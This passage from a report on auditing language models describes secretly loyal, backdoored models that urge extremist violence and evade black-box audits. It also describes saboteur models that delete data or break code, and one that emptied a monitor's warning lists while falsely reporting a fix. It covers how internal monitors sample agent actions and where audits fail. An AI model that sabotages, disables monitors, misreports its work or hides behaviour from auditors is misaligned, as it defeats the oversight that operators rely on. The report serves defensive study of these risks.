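| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | +0.43% |
| Following instructions | −0.44 points |
| Mathematics problems, answer in any format | −0.91 points |
| Mathematics problems, answer in the required format | −1.69 points |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. If the model gives the actual words of the text probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is

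exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ)/n).

A perplexity of 10 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely words. An increase of 0.43% would raise the perplexity to 10.043.

The mathematics test had 512 problems, so a drop of 0.91 points amounts to fewer than five problems. Compressing a model without tampering with it can lower its score by about as much. A customer who investigated every drop of this size would investigate many harmless copies.

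Overall accuracy can also hide changes that cancel out. On one set of ordinary reviews, the backdoored Llama models' error rate was 0.73 percentage points higher on positive reviews and 0.55 points lower on negative ones. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.09 points, although about 46 of some 4,000 answers had changed.

Liu and colleagues therefore recommend checking signed build records and file hashes instead of relying on benchmarks. They also recommend counting errors separately for each correct answer, and testing strings similar to the trigger on varied text. Some of their backdoors seemed precise on short business reviews, but symbols similar to the trigger raised the error rate by 9 to 10 points on longer film reviews. A verifier would need some idea of the trigger to try similar strings. For AI systems that edit weights, Liu and colleagues recommend working in an isolated workspace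 and reloading the finished model in a fresh process before testing it.

### A model with a narrow secret loyalty

An insider who wanted a model to serve a particular person might prefer a trigger that depends on the meaning of the whole conversation over a simple one such as a symbol. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built models of this kind and tried to detect them without looking at the weights.

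They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to favour a particular politician. If a user held extreme views and acting on them would benefit this politician, the model encouraged extreme action, such as violence or sabotage. Otherwise it behaved like an ordinary assistant. Many of the 60,237 artificial training conversations showed the model refusing because the user was not extreme or supported someone else.

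In new conversations that met the condition, the models showed the loyalty about 70% of the time at all three sizes. They showed it in at most 2.5% of conversations without the condition and at most 1% of conversations about other politicians. A 7-billion-weight model trained without the refusals was less selective, showing the behaviour in 22% of conversations without the condition and 19% of conversations about other politicians, mostly politicians similar to the beneficiary. An auditor would be more likely to notice an attack made this carelessly.

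In ordinary chats, the altered models were almost the same as the originals. Lamerton and Roger measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to each possible next word. If the original gives word v the probability P(v) and the altered model gives it Q(v), the divergence is

D = sum over v of P(v) ln(P(v)/Q(v)),

averaged over all positions in the text. The unit is the nat, and identical predictions give zero. For example, if the original gives two words 50% each and the altered model gives them 55% and 45%, the divergence is 0.005 nats. The three altered models averaged between 0.0019 and 0.0043. This was partly by design, because their training penalised divergence in ordinary chats.

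The researchers then audited the models at five levels of knowledge. At each level they used five techniques:

- asking the model directly about its loyalty;
- writing the start of its answer for it;
- writing the start of a supposedly private note for it;
- prompting it without the usual chat format;
- letting it write the user's side of the conversation as well.

Each technique produced 30 answers per model and level. The table gives the share of all 150 answers that revealed the loyalty.

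| What the auditor knew | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The condition, but not the beneficiary | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The beneficiary, but not the condition | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Both | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

Knowing the condition helped only when the auditor also knew the beneficiary, and even then most answers revealed nothing. An AI judge flagged 106 answers across all the audits, but the researchers checked each one by hand and found that 35 were false alarms. This check ruled out every alarm raised on the original models. Models under pressure often invent a hidden objective, so a confession does not prove that one exists.

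Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model, did no better without knowing both the condition and the beneficiary. When it knew both, it brought out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its 20 conversations with each altered model. But the smallest unaltered model also gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of conversations.

An auditor can allow for this by repeating the audit with other names. When the 7-billion-weight model was given prompts about the politician it was loyal to, 18% of 50 answers revealed the loyalty, compared with 4% to 8% for four other politicians. A thorough auditor could try every plausible combination of condition and beneficiary, but with 20 conditions, 100 beneficiaries and 20 conversations for each combination, the audit would need 40,000 conversations.

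### Finding the loyalty in the training data

Lamerton and Roger also tried to detect the attack in the training data. They mixed the poisoned conversations into three larger sets of real user chats. Models trained on these sets still showed the loyalty in 56% to 65% of conversations that met the condition. They then had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random conversations from each set on a scale from 1 (fine) to 5 (very concerning).

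| Poisoned share of the set | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned | Poisoned conversations expected in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 12 or 13 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 3 |

These counts suggest that the monitor gave its highest rating to between a third and a half of the poisoned conversations and about 2% of the harmless ones, but they are too small to give reliable rates. With one poisoned conversation among three flagged, for instance, the true proportion could be almost anything. At a 2% false alarm rate, investigators would have to check 2,000 of every 100,000 harmless conversations.

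The result is still encouraging because this attack needed so much data. An ordinary backdoor triggered by a fixed phrase worked every time after 896 training examples, while the loyalty needed the full set of about 60,000. A reviewer who sampled 1,000 conversations from the least poisoned set would expect to find about 31 poisoned ones. However, the poisoned examples openly encouraged harm, and Lamerton and Roger warn that subtler data, like that used in Phantom Transfer, might pass such a monitor.

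The researchers acknowledge other limitations. Their samples were small, and the AI judge that measured how often the loyalty appeared tended to overcount. The loyalty appeared less reliably in Petri's conversations than in the researchers' own tests, so some audits may have failed because the behaviour was fragile. A well-funded attacker might make it more reliable. The researchers also did not try white-box methods, which might do better. For example, Haselhorst and colleagues' comparison of internal activity responds to prompts close in meaning to a trigger.

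### What a run of clean answers proves

Testing often produces only acceptable answers. Such a result limits how high the failure rate can be, as with the 13 clean models that passed Microsoft's scanner. If the failure rate is p, the probability that n randomly chosen prompts all produce acceptable answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n acceptable answers the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n.

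For 10,000 clean answers, the limit is 0.03%. A service that answers ten million requests a day could fail 3,000 of them and still be within that limit. For the 30 clean answers from each of Lamerton and Roger's techniques, a slightly different formula gives a limit of 11%. For all 150 answers at one level, the limit is about 2%.

The calculation assumes that the tester recognises every failure. A tester who notices only half of them has to double the limit to 0.06%. This matters for harms that are hard to see in one answer, such as a slight preference for one supplier.

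The limit also applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts. If all 10,000 came from office work, they provide no evidence about conversations with political extremists. Sampling from real use is better but can still miss a rare condition. If one request in a million meets the condition, a sample of 10,000 has only a 1% chance of containing such a request. The overall failure rate would be tiny, but an attacker might need only one success at the right moment.

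A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview discusses this problem and relies mainly on records of real use by Anthropic staff, which the model cannot mistake for a test but which covers fewer strange or hostile situations. Anthropic also ran tests while suppressing the model's internal signals linked to recognising a test. Some kinds of misbehaviour became modestly more common, but Anthropic had no direct evidence that this technique would reliably expose a model that misbehaved only outside tests.

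### Blind audits

In a blind audit, one team trains a model to have a hidden objective and other people try to discover it. This tests auditing better than a trial in which the auditors already know the objective.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an early test of whether teams could find a model's hidden objective. They trained a model to do whatever it believed its scoring system would reward, even when users would not want it. According to a summary by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, three of four teams found the objective. Those three had access to the weights and the training data, and they used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke unusual behaviour, and analysis of the training data. The fourth team could only send prompts and did not find the objective.

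In January 2026, Anthropic's researchers tested a version of the audit that the company performs before releasing a model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. The researchers mixed these with two harmless models. An automated auditor held about 2,100 conversations based on 700 instructions, and a human auditor had two hours to study the results.

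The human auditor identified all five models correctly. They estimated a chance above 97% that each saboteur was trying to sabotage the company, and a chance below 50% for each harmless model. The automated auditor's own report and scores exposed only one saboteur. It had usually flagged the incriminating conversations of the other two, but these had little effect on the average of thousands of scores. The human found these conversations by reading the ones with the highest scores.

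The saboteurs did not stand out because the two harmless models used as a baseline misbehaved more than Anthropic's released model, Sonnet 4.5. Treutlein and colleagues think the automated auditor would have succeeded alone if the harmless models had behaved as well as Sonnet 4.5. On the other hand, the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide, and some wrote openly about their aim, so an insider's model would probably be harder to catch.

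In a later exercise, Anthropic made the sabotage less obvious by training a model to add faults to code only after it had been used several times with the same memory file. The company's audit missed the sabotage, but the system that monitors models in use detected the harmful behaviour, and another monitor detected the training data. This was the latest of four such exercises, and the audits had succeeded in the first three.

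Pre-release audits can miss unplanned misbehaviour too. In a 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits had given no warning of misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

*AuditBench* (2026) lets researchers compare auditing methods on many models. It provides 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and an AI agent that investigates them with a choice of tools. The agent did best with black-box tools, and its success depended on how the behaviour had been trained into the model. The black-box result is consistent with the 2025 exercise, in which the team without the weights failed, because an agent may use a tool badly even when the tool gives accurate clues. *AuditBench* calls this problem the tool-to-agent gap.

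Auditors can also have different levels of access to a model. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) studies how the level of access trades off against the number of questions an auditor may ask and the size of the network that analyses the answers. In its trial on detecting lies, the auditor starts with the text of a reply, then adds the probability of each word, then the model's internal layers one at a time. A supplier could give an outside auditor word probabilities without handing over the weights.

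### Noticing that a model has changed

A supplier can change a model after an audit, and a customer who uses it over the internet might not notice. Checking which weights a server runs requires a trusted copy or the supplier's help. A customer with neither can send the same prompts at regular intervals and compare the answers with earlier ones.

The same model often gives different answers to one prompt, because it usually picks words partly at random. The customer therefore needs many answers to each prompt. Suppose a model recommended a certain supplier in 50 of 100 answers in January and in 70 of 100 in March. A permutation test can estimate how easily chance could produce this difference:

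1. Put all 200 answers together.
2. Divide them at random into two groups of 100 and note the difference between the groups.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Count how often the difference is 20 or more.

Here it would be 20 or more in only about 0.6% of random divisions, so the model or its settings have probably changed.

For longer answers, the customer can use any sensible measure of how much two texts differ, such as the share of phrases they do not have in common. Let B be the average difference between a January answer and a March answer, and let J and M be the average differences between two answers from the same month. The quantity

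T = 2B − J − M

should be close to zero if the model has not changed. The customer can find out whether T is unusually large by shuffling the answers in the same way.

A customer who tests many prompts will get false alarms. With 200 prompts and a threshold of 1%, an unchanged model would cause two per round on average. A threshold of 0.025% (5% divided by 200) would keep the chance of any false alarm in a round to about 5%, but the change from 50 to 70 recommendations would no longer raise an alarm. It is often better to keep the 1% threshold and collect new answers to any prompt that raises an alarm.

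Even a small difference between two models can be detected with enough text. Suppose a verifier has both the original and the altered 7-billion-weight model from Lamerton and Roger's study, which diverged by 0.0043 nats per token. Over 3,000 tokens written by the original, the divergence adds up to about 13 nats, so the text would typically be several hundred thousand times more probable under the original than under the altered model. A customer without both models needs more text.

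Comparing a model's answers to the same prompts over time can show that the model has changed, but not whether it has a backdoor. Suppliers often update models, compress them or alter their standing instructions, and any of these can change the answers. A customer should ask for notice of planned changes and investigate any that the supplier didn't announce. The test will miss a backdoor that was already present when the customer collected the first answers, or one that none of the prompts activates.

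The prompts should cover decisions that someone might want to influence, such as purchases, political questions and security-related code. Asking the same question about several companies or politicians, as Lamerton and Roger did, is useful because an ordinary update is less likely to favour just one of them. Customers should keep the prompts private so that nobody can train the model to answer them normally.

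### Logs of an agent's tool use

An AI agent is a model that can use tools, for example to open files, run commands or send messages. An operator can log each tool call with its arguments, the time and the task the user requested. The tool's software should write this log, because the model's account of what it did may be wrong.

A log of an agent's tool calls resembles a record of system calls, and an operator can build a baseline from it in the same way, by storing the usual short sequences of calls and flagging new ones. For example, an agent that normally reads a support request, searches a manual and drafts a reply has no obvious reason to open a password file.

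This works well for an agent with one narrow job. A general coding agent gets a different task each time, so new sequences are normal. It may also take different steps when given the same task twice, so a verifier comparing two versions of an agent has to run each task several times and compare how often each action occurs. Lily can compare two versions of a program on a single input.

Unlike system-call records, tool logs can include the user's request, so a reader can judge whether an action serves it. In one of Treutlein and colleagues' tests, a user asked a saboteur model to repair a monitoring program that kept running out of memory. The model replaced the program's lists of warning signs with empty lists and reported that it had fixed the problem. A system-call baseline would probably have shown only a normal file edit, but anyone who compared the edit with the request could see that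 the model had disabled the monitor.

People cannot read every log, so developers use other models to read most of them. Anthropic's April 2026 report describes two such monitors for use inside the company. One reads the model's output, including its written reasoning, and covers all output from the most common agent programs for most staff. The other also reads the prompts, and checks a random 25% of the steps in which those programs take an action. If a task has ten such steps, the chance that it checks at least one is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%.

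The first monitor flagged 72% of artificial examples of misaligned reasoning and 1.2% of real internal traffic. If almost all of that traffic was harmless, 1.2% is roughly the false alarm rate. A flag then raises the odds of misbehaviour about 60-fold, compared with 450-fold for Lily on commits. If one output in 100,000 were harmful, a million outputs would produce about 12,000 false alarms and about seven correct ones. Anthropic therefore filters out common false alarms and summarises the remaining flags, and its researchers read about 50 of the most worrying records each week.

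These monitors work after the event, so they are most useful when somebody can still undo the damage. They also depend partly on the agent's written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that this reasoning is becoming a less reliable signal. Operators can also keep system-call and network records for the machine the agent works on, and these records do not depend on the agent's written reasoning.
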